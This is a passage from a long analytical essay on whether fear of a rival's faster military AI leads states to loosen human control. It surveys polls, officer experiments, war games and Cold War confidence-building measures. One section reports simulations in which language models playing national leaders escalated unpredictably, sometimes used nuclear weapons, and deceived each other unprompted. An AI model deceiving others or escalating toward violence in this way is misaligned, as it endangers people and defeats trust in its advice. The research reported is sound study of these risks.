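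Her method is better for learning what people think unprompted. His is more useful here because it is closer to what happens when a president announces that the enemy is ahead. But his respondents had to take the premise as given and heard nobody dispute it, whereas in 1960 Americans heard Kennedy assert a missile gap and Eisenhower deny it.

In two later polls, support for developing military AI rose when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries were developing it. In 2018 Brookings, a Washington research institute, found that 30 percent of adult internet users thought the United States should develop AI for warfare, 39 percent did not and 32 percent were unsure. If adversaries were already doing so, 45 percent were in favor and 25 percent against. The 2,000 respondents were older than the population and more likely to be male, according to C4ISRNET's *How Americans feel about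 the robots of war* (2018). Gallup asked specifically about autonomous weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 39 percent were in favor and 48 percent opposed. If other nations developed the weapons first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent opposed.

Support rose 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other. The undecided share barely changed in either, so nearly all the net gain came from people who had been opposed. If nobody moved the other way, the Gallup figures divide Americans into three main groups: about 39 percent would develop the weapons whatever other countries did, 14 percent would do so only if others went first, and 32 percent would refuse even then. In the threshold game described earlier, a belief about a rival matters only to players in the middle group.

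Neither question was about human control, though, and a person can support developing a weapon without wanting anyone to use it. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll in which only 21 percent of Americans would develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent would research them but not deploy them. Yet 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use it. Much of the support that appears when a poll mentions a rival may therefore be for developing the weapons as a precaution, and it could grow without more people wanting to remove human approval. Republicans were 19 points more likely than Democrats to favor deployment, a bigger difference than mentioning a rival made in either of the earlier polls.

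Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend less on the kind of enemy than on the risk of hitting the wrong target. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied that risk and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about risk changed support in similar ways across the four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier American experiment by Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, compared worries about accidents, responsibility and human dignity, and found that the danger of misidentifying a target reduced approval the most.

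Opposition to removing people altogether is widespread. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may regard dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. That fits the idea that fear of a rival loosens attitudes, but the survey cannot show which came first, and someone with hawkish views may both distrust Russia and favor new weapons.

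People's reasons for objecting to autonomous weapons may affect how easily news of a rival's program changes their minds. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how stable an attitude is depends on how much it rests on moral conviction and on whether a person cares about the weapon's inherent nature or its results. If they are right, news of a rival's program should mostly sway people who worry about results, because a new threat changes what they expect to happen if their own state holds back. The news doesn't address the objection that a machine should never decide to kill.

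### Officers and officials

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran an experiment on military officers, who unlike the public might write rules of engagement. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will draw its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system in a hypothetical war and rated how far they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the system's precision, its autonomy and which other country had adopted it. He expected officers to trust the system more if China or Russia also had it.

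In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), average trust was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 whichever country had adopted the system. The table gives the main results.

| Feature | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full instead of shared with a person | −0.09 |
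| Oversight | International rules instead of none | +0.09 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Country that also has it | Adversary instead of ally or partner | None detected |

Trust fell by a further 0.12 when a fully autonomous system was also meant for strikes. In an earlier summary for the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko wrote that a lack of oversight reduced trust even when officers learned that China or Russia was adopting the technology. One officer saw a rival's progress as a reason for caution, much as Senator Gallego did, noting that if China had adopted a system, it might also have developed ways to defeat it.

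This is the best evidence so far against the claim that a belief about a rival changes how military officers think, but it has three weaknesses. First, every officer read about a large war against "a peer adversary", so the descriptions differed in who else had the technology but not in whether the enemy was strong. Second, the sample was small, with a little over 800 ratings, or about 135 for each of the six countries. For autonomy, where the ratings were split three ways, the margin of error was about 0.03 on either side. Each country had half as many ratings, which would make the margin about 0.04, so a difference of 0.05 between two countries could easily have escaped notice. Third, Lushenko measured trust, and an officer may distrust a weapon and still switch it to automatic for fear of losing without it.

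Lushenko repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed the most to the mission. If the difference is generational, military attitudes could loosen over the coming decades as these cadets are promoted, regardless of beliefs about China. If it comes from inexperience, the cadets may become more cautious as they serve.

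A survey of officials gave results similar to those of the experiment on officers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of them current or former government employees, in mid-2026. The risk of military AI that they most often ranked in their top three, chosen by 62 percent, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle. Weapons that kill without human authorization, which most respondents would rule out, came second, and the possibility that adversaries' AI would erode American superiority came third. Ninety-six percent said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

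The same people think their own side is slow. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, and one wrote that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". Slow purchasing made up about a quarter of the answers on what holds the military back. So they attribute this tempo disadvantage to procurement and institutional culture rather than to the time officers take to approve attacks. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed.

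Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks, and 111 took part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey, and people already worried about those dangers may have been more likely to respond. The survey had no comparison group, so it shows what this community thinks but not what would change its members' views.

### Crisis games with human players

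War games put players in a position closer to a government's, because they must act and then deal with the other side's response. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the closest to a direct test. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran games simulating crises between nuclear powers, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. They ran the games as a randomized trial, varying how much players knew about the rival's use of AI across its national security agencies. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

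Strategy here means how players handled the rival, for example by threatening or negotiating. A government could keep the same strategy and still give its air-defense crews less time to approve a shot. The result counts against the idea that fear of a rival's AI makes leaders more aggressive, but it is only indirect evidence on whether that fear makes them delegate decisions to AI. It also fits Lushenko's finding that experienced people do not respond to news of a rival's AI as the public does.

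RAND's game is the one in which players did loosen control, by setting their systems to operate autonomously to signal resolve. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, in which players managed a confrontation where both sides had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation.

Most versions of the claim about tempo leave out this second finding. A player who takes people out of the loop signals that nobody will be there to back down, which could make a threat more convincing. This motive has nothing to do with keeping up with a faster enemy. The signal also works much better in a game than it would at sea, because a game's organizers can tell the other side that people are out of the loop, whereas a real rival may not believe an announcement.

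The finding about escalation depends on the designers' assumptions, because no autonomous fleets exist and they must decide what the machines do. A rule that machines return fire at once, for example, will produce fast escalation. The game shows how an accident could happen if those assumptions were right. RAND recommended running more scenarios. Its researchers did not compare players who thought the rival was faster with players who thought it was slower, so the game cannot show that fear of a faster rival led players to choose the autonomous settings.

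RAND also tested how useful autonomy might be in a land battle. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game so that companies of troops could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. Such a wargame can help a planner estimate what a force would gain by delegating, one of the quantities in the threshold game, but it does not measure how beliefs about a rival affect the decision to delegate.

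### Fast decisions at a screen

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Over-reliance on the AI followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

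In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the original public sample who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets gave up a correct answer for a wrong one suggested by AI 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the comparison group. These figures understate the problem because the AI was right in many of those rounds. Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

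The cadets responded more to evidence of reliability than to whether the adviser was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same, at 6.5 and 6.1 percent. Well-trained reviewers should behave this way, and the result suggests that cutting tests would remove information they use.

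The researchers also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and concluded that training had not reduced distrust of machines. This figure is probably misleading, because they counted a rejection whenever someone received correct advice and did not switch answers. Cadets received AI advice in about 519 of the easier rounds, and the calculation covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the person's first answer already matched the advice and there was no reason to switch. The true rate must be lower, but the published totals do not show by how much.

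Skill explains some of the difference between the groups. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance, so the public had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the cadets took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become common, and the researchers could not prove that military training was the cause.

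On tempo, the experiment shows that a person with seconds to decide can still catch some of a machine's errors. It doesn't show how that ability declines as time runs out, because the comparison of bias leaves out the harder rounds. The participants also had no commander asking for more targets. Kahn and colleagues warn that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not the operator. The Defense Science Board's finding about Patriot crews in 2003 was similar.

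### Language models as players

Experienced players are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have used large language models, the software behind chatbots, to play governments. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models control of simulated countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback about its answers.

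In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a nuclear crisis simulation in which three newer models each played a national leader. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the models deceived each other without being told to, escalated under pressure, and never chose to accommodate an opponent. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The researchers warn that a model may imitate human language without reasoning as people do, and that its answers depend on how its developers trained it.

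These games are evidence about the models, but only weak evidence about what a fearful defense ministry would do, because the models have no careers, rival services or memory of the attack on the Stark. The results would bear on human control if a government let such a model advise its leaders, since a commander short of time might follow an adviser that favors escalation. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* rightly notes that human players are idiosyncratic too, and that organizers can seldom repeat a game often enough to average out their quirks. Researchers could run thousands of simulated games to find which descriptions of a rival matter most, then test the most promising ones on people.

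### The experiment nobody has published

None of the studies above changed what people believed about a rival's speed and then measured whether they loosened human control. Horowitz, Lushenko and CSIS came closest by varying what they told participants about other countries' AI, but they measured support, trust and strategy. They also told participants that a rival had the technology or was building it, not that the rival was faster.

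In other experiments, researchers choose the level of human control and measure opinion. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied a system's autonomy and asked Americans whether they supported using force, trusted the system and blamed the operator when it killed civilians. A test of the claim about tempo would let participants choose the level of control.

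A direct test would recruit officers who write or apply rules of engagement. Each would command the defense of the same ship or base after reading an intelligence briefing. The briefings would differ only in whether the rival's weapons detect, decide and strike faster than the officer's own, at the same speed, or more slowly. The officers would then decide whether a person should be in, on or out of the loop, how long a review should last, and how much testing a new system needs before use. Researchers could then observe choices about human control instead of inferring them from opinions about AI.

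The researchers would also have to vary the physical threat separately from the briefing. Half of each group might face missiles that leave 50 seconds to decide, and the other half missiles that leave four seconds. If officers loosened control only when they had four seconds, the cause would be the incoming fire. If officers who had read that the rival was faster also loosened control when they had 50 seconds, the cause would be that belief. Adding a jammed radio link to some versions would test whether lost communications are the cause, which is the explanation that best fits the drones in Ukraine.

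Next, the researchers would withdraw the briefing and tell officers that the estimate of the rival's speed was wrong. They would tell half of the officers that the rival had loosened its own control in the meantime, and the other half that it had not. The threshold game predicts that officers who think the rival has loosened control will keep their own loose, and that those who think it has not will tighten theirs again. Historians can hardly test this prediction because governments seldom correct an estimate without other things changing as well.

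The main obstacle is finding enough officers. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people in each, where p is the share who choose the looser option. If p is about one half and the difference is the 14 points Gallup found, each group needs about 204 officers, so a single comparison takes four times as many as Lushenko had. For an effect half that size, each group needs about 816. Asking each officer to judge several cases would reduce these numbers but make it easier to guess what the researchers were looking for. If officers decided in teams of five, as they might in a war game, detecting the 14-point difference would take about 2,000 players. Few games are nearly that large, so a game that finds no effect may simply have been too small.

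Staff colleges already teach officers to plan under rules of engagement, and an instructor could randomly assign different briefings about a rival's speed in an existing exercise. A military that ran such a test would have some reason to keep the results secret, since a rival could use them to learn which boasts would lead its officers to loosen human control of AI.

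## Confidence-building measures that eased earlier fears

No experiment has shown what would reassure a state that thinks its rival is faster, but rivals have tried to reduce similar fears through agreements. Starting in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union adopted confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that reduce fear and misreading without necessarily limiting weapons. Most of these measures changed what each side knew about the other and left launch procedures unchanged.

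### A hotline meant to slow leaders down

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to pass through embassies, code rooms and translation. To get the news to Washington sooner, Khrushchev finally announced on Moscow radio that he would withdraw the missiles. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) reports that the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had proposed a direct line between the two leaders in 1958, but that negotiations stalled until the crisis showed the need for one. When the two governments signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, Kennedy (1963) said that an "age of fast-moving events" required quick and dependable communication.

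The hotline was a teletype link. Staff in one capital typed the message, and staff in the other received and translated it. Planners chose writing because they feared that a phone call would produce hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslations. They wanted messages to arrive quickly while still giving leaders time to consider their answers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*, the United States wanted to reserve the line for military crises that moved too quickly for normal consultation.

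American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis on June 5, 1967, when Israel went to war with its Arab neighbors. They had exchanged 20 messages by June 10, according to the State Department. But they had not used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. The Soviets had started the crisis in May by giving Egypt a false report that Israeli troops were massing near Syria. Simon and Simon think the Soviets drafted Premier Kosygin's vague first message before the fighting began, possibly to gain time for the Arab armies.

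The hotline worked better once the leaders had specific facts to clear up. On June 6 President Johnson objected to Soviet press reports that American forces had joined the Israeli attack, and told Kosygin "you know where our carriers are". According to the notes to *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967), Soviet ships had been shadowing the carriers for days and could confirm that the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from the countries at war. Moscow checked with its own ships, found that Johnson was right, and dropped the accusation from its media. Kosygin did not tell Johnson this, and American diplomats kept rebutting the charge for days.

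Two days later, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, killing 34 of its crew. The US Sixth Fleet ordered two carriers to launch eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. Moscow could have seen this as the United States entering the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate. American officials gave the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington the same explanation, according to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so.

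On June 10, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped. The two sides exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no threat in return but moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, and the fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline only sometimes eased tension, and they credit level-headed Americans more than the equipment for the outcome on June 10. They also point out that a fast channel can overtake useful slower ones. A KGB officer was supposed to ask an American official over lunch how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but the crisis had passed by the time they met.

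The hotline's faster transmission did not make the leaders decide faster. Johnson's June 6 message took 22 minutes to reach Moscow, but it answered one that Kosygin had sent about five hours earlier. Most of the delay came from people reading, consulting and drafting. A leader with half an hour to respond to a missile warning could use the hotline to ask a question or deny an attack, but would have no time to negotiate.

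### Notice of launches and accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorized event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create a risk of war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. Most tests fell outside this rule. A Soviet missile fired from Kazakhstan to Kamchatka, for example, never left Soviet territory, though American sensors could detect its launch.

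Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed crisis centers where American and Soviet officers would work together. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to a more modest version, a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, staffed around the clock by its own country. The centers exchange standard notices over a dedicated link and do not negotiate. In May 1988 each side promised at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area.

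The American center sends each launch notice to the Moscow center, which passes it to the military. The military then has to pass it to its radar crews. If a missile rises from the stated area on the stated day, the crews can match it to the notice instead of treating it as a possible attack.

Launch notices reduce the number of alarming launches but make an unannounced launch more alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's sensors detect 20 foreign test launches a year and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real attack each year. Without notices, each launch has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being an attack. If notices cover 19 of the 20, officers can set those aside, but the unannounced launch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, which is twenty times higher.

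In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and reported a possible missile. Norway had notified the Russian government of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice was never passed on to the crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase. Analysts still dispute how close he came to considering a response.

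States have mostly kept the launch agreement, even during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. On November 21, 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that a notice had come through the risk reduction channel. The 1988 agreement did not cover a missile of that range. Russia still warned a government that was arming its enemy, presumably because American satellites would see the launch but could not tell what kind of warhead the missile carried. The warning is good evidence that Moscow valued the channel, but weaker evidence that the notice changed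 what Washington did, since a single missile flying toward Ukraine was unlikely to start a nuclear exchange.

### Rules for ships at close quarters

In the 1960s the American and Soviet navies often followed and blocked each other's ships and aimed weapons at them. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The historian David Winkler attributes the rise in incidents to the expansion of the Soviet navy after the Cuban crisis and to American operations off Vietnam, which brought the two fleets closer together (U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*).

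The two navies feared that a captain would mistake harassment for an attack. A captain who sees missile launchers swing toward his ship has perhaps a minute to decide whether it is a bluff. On May 25, 1972, Warner, then secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which banned some of the moves that forced that decision. Ships may not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and ships watching a formation must stay out of its way. The negotiators set no minimum distance between ships and left captains to judge how close was safe.

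The rules came with a procedure for complaints. Each navy usually gives three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, reports incidents through naval attachés, and meets the other every year to review them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 1973, after the first review, the two sides added a protocol that forbade simulated attacks on nonmilitary ships. Personal trust also helped. Admiral Alekseyev, the head of the Soviet delegation, praised the honesty of his American counterpart, Admiral Weinel, to listeners in Washington, though Weinel had won his trust under false pretenses, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016).

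Incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, according to Pedrozo (2012), which is the nearest thing to a measured effect for any of these measures. The Naval Historical Foundation also reports a substantial fall over the agreement's first decade. But other things changed too. American forces were leaving Vietnam, which reduced the number of places where the fleets met, and both governments wanted better relations. Incidents per encounter would be a better measure. The Soviet navy was growing and sailing farther in the 1970s, so that rate may have fallen even more than the count, but the published figures don't show how often the fleets met.

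Events after relations soured are better evidence that the agreement itself had an effect. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review (Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022)). In 1983 the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck of the Korean airliner. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to contest their right to sail through Soviet territorial waters. The agreement did not settle that question, and the two governments resolved it in a separate statement the following year.

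The U.S. and Russian navies kept using the Incidents at Sea agreement as relations worsened. They reaffirmed it in Naples in June 2016, after a year of aggressive Russian encounters with American ships, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). They were still holding the annual review in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). The agreement therefore probably did not depend only on friendly relations.

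### Watching exercises and territory

In Europe the main fear was that an army would use an exercise as cover for an attack. In January 1984, about ten weeks after Able Archer, 35 countries opened a conference in Stockholm to address it. The agreement they reached in September 1986 required a state to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite foreign observers if 17,000 troops took part. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had never before accepted compulsory inspections of its forces on its soil. American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

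Even so, the Stockholm rules would not have covered Able Archer, because the exercise moved few troops. The rules were based on numbers of soldiers and tanks because outsiders can count them.

The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of information on forces and a right to ask about unusual military activity, with an answer due within 48 hours. Later versions lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops for giving advance notice of an exercise and 13,000 for inviting observers. Russia got around these rules by running large snap exercises, which were exempt from advance notice because the troops themselves had none, and by declaring 12,700 troops for its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus, just under the threshold for observers. It also refused to update the document. In February 2022 Ukraine formally asked Russia to explain the forces gathering near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not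 answer in time, and it invaded less than two weeks after the request.

Inspections could not have calmed Ukraine, because its fear was correct. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian troops, and American officials had published their intelligence. When such a fear is correct, a confidence-building measure gives little warning unless the rival complies.

Open Skies addressed a broader fear, that a rival was hiding forces. Eisenhower proposed mutual photographic flights in 1955, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. Satellites later photographed Soviet territory without permission, and their pictures ended fears of a missile gap. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty revived the idea of mutual flights. It took effect in 2002 and grew to 34 members. A state gave 72 hours' notice of a flight, filed a flight plan on arrival, and flew with the host's representatives aboard. The treaty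 limited sensors to a resolution of about 30 centimeters, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. Members flew more than 1,500 missions.

The Open Skies flights mattered most to smaller countries without their own satellites and least to the United States, whose satellites took better pictures. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it refused part of a flight over a large military exercise. The Trump administration cited such violations when it left the treaty in November 2020, over the objections of many allies. Russia left in December 2021. It is hard to blame either withdrawal on the treaty's design, because members had raised most of the disputes about flights for years without leaving. The more likely cause is that the United States no longer thought the pictures were worth the disputes.

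New START expired on February 5, 2026. It had capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and given each side 18 inspections a year and regular data on the other's missiles and bombers. The two sides also exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty, mostly through the risk reduction centers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked about a successor. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that by late September the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that those talks should have begun "yesterday". Each side now has to rely more on its own spies and satellites, which cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

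### Restraint without a treaty in 1991

The closest precedent for giving time back to decision-makers is a pair of speeches from 1991. In August of that year, hard-liners tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and American officials feared that he or his successors would lose control of thousands of small nuclear weapons spread across a collapsing country. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also immediately took strategic bombers off alert, along with the 450 Minuteman II missiles due for retirement under a new treaty, and asked Gorbachev to do the same.

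Gorbachev answered eight days later, on October 5. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells and other short-range weapons, took Soviet heavy bombers off alert, and stood down 503 intercontinental missiles. The treaty the two men had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate.

Taking weapons off alert lengthens the time needed to use them, which a hotline cannot do. A bomber on alert has its weapons aboard and a crew ready to leave within minutes. Once its weapons are back in storage, it needs many hours or days to prepare. A president who fears an imminent strike can no longer send the bomber at once, but also no longer has to decide at once whether to send it. The rival can also see some of the preparations to put it back on alert. Bush ended the continuous alert of American bombers in a day, after more than thirty years.

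Taking the Minuteman II missiles off alert brought only partial relief, because they made up about 45 percent of American land-based strategic missiles and the other 550 stayed ready to launch. The option to fire those missiles under attack, added to the war plan in 1979, also remained. A president facing a missile warning in 1992 had no more time to review it than Carter had.

No one verified the promises. The Soviet military had brought its tactical weapons back to Russia from the other republics by May 1992, the result Washington wanted most. But American officials later accused Russia of not completing the eliminations it had promised, and outside analysts estimate that it still has between one and two thousand warheads for shorter-range weapons. In 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was placing some in Belarus.

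Bush could go first because he no longer expected a Soviet attack, his submarines could retaliate for any strike, and the army did not much want its nuclear artillery. In the earlier game, L, the loss from keeping human control against a rival that delegates, had become small. It would have been much harder for a government that still thought waiting could be fatal to give the same speech.

In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. With the targets removed, a missile launched by accident might have landed in the ocean, but neither side gained more time to decide whether to launch. The change was made in software, so crews could restore the targets within seconds or minutes, and neither side could check the other's settings.

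### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have communication links much like those of the Cold War, but the US-China links have a poor record. The two countries set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on Hainan. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would take his call. In August 2022, China suspended several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, it refused Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak with his counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

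The equipment worked in each case, but Chinese leaders chose not to use it. They treat contact between the two militaries as something to withdraw when the United States offends them, especially over Taiwan. They also have little interest in making encounters safer, because these usually happen close to China and Beijing would prefer the American ships and aircraft to leave. Raul Pedrozo gave a similar reason in a 2012 article for not copying the Incidents at Sea Agreement with China, since the two countries disagree about whether American forces may operate in those waters at all.

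Military talks between the United States and China resumed after Xi Jinping met Biden in November 2023. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart the following April, as many such contacts were reopening (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024). In November 2024 the Chinese minister declined to meet him, the first breakdown in a year (Robertson, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, 2024). Nuclear talks were less successful. The two governments held one meeting on arms control in November 2023, and China refused to hold another because of American arms transfers to Taiwan (Liang, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

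China has been more willing to give notice of missile launches than to talk by phone, possibly because a notice does not commit it to a conversation. It signed an agreement with Russia in 2009 to announce ballistic missile launches, and in September 2024 it told the United States before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, which the Pentagon welcomed.

Relations improved again in the autumn of 2026. The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported in September that China and the United States were discussing better communication channels. Their militaries held a fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, which Beijing said was about avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026)). The American account mentions that they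 discussed additional channels but not that they set any up (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). Later that month officers met in Shanghai to review how well each side had followed their 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). This review is the closest US-Chinese equivalent of the old Soviet-American naval review.

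On November 19 Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise is one sentence in their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), and they gave no date or agenda for the dialogue. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's accompanying remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts first. That is more than China had offered before, but only an answered call in a real crisis would show that the old pattern had changed.

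### Whether calm came first

| Measure | Relations at the time | After relations worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Thaw after the Cuban crisis | Both sides kept it |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Détente | Reviews still took place in 2019 |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Improving under Gorbachev | Russia continued them in 2023 |
| Stockholm and Vienna, 1986 and 1990 | Improving, then friendly | Russia evaded the rules and then ignored them |
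| 1991 initiatives | Cold War ending | Partly kept, never verified |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Friendly | The United States and Russia left |
| US–China military talks | Changeable | China repeatedly suspended them |

Calmer relations clearly helped produce the agreements, since the superpowers signed almost all of them during a thaw, but the ideas were usually older. Schelling proposed the hotline five years before it existed, and Eisenhower proposed Open Skies 37 years before the treaty. The Stockholm negotiators made little progress until Gorbachev accepted inspections. Governments tended to take an old proposal seriously after a scare, and were able to sign it once the politics changed.

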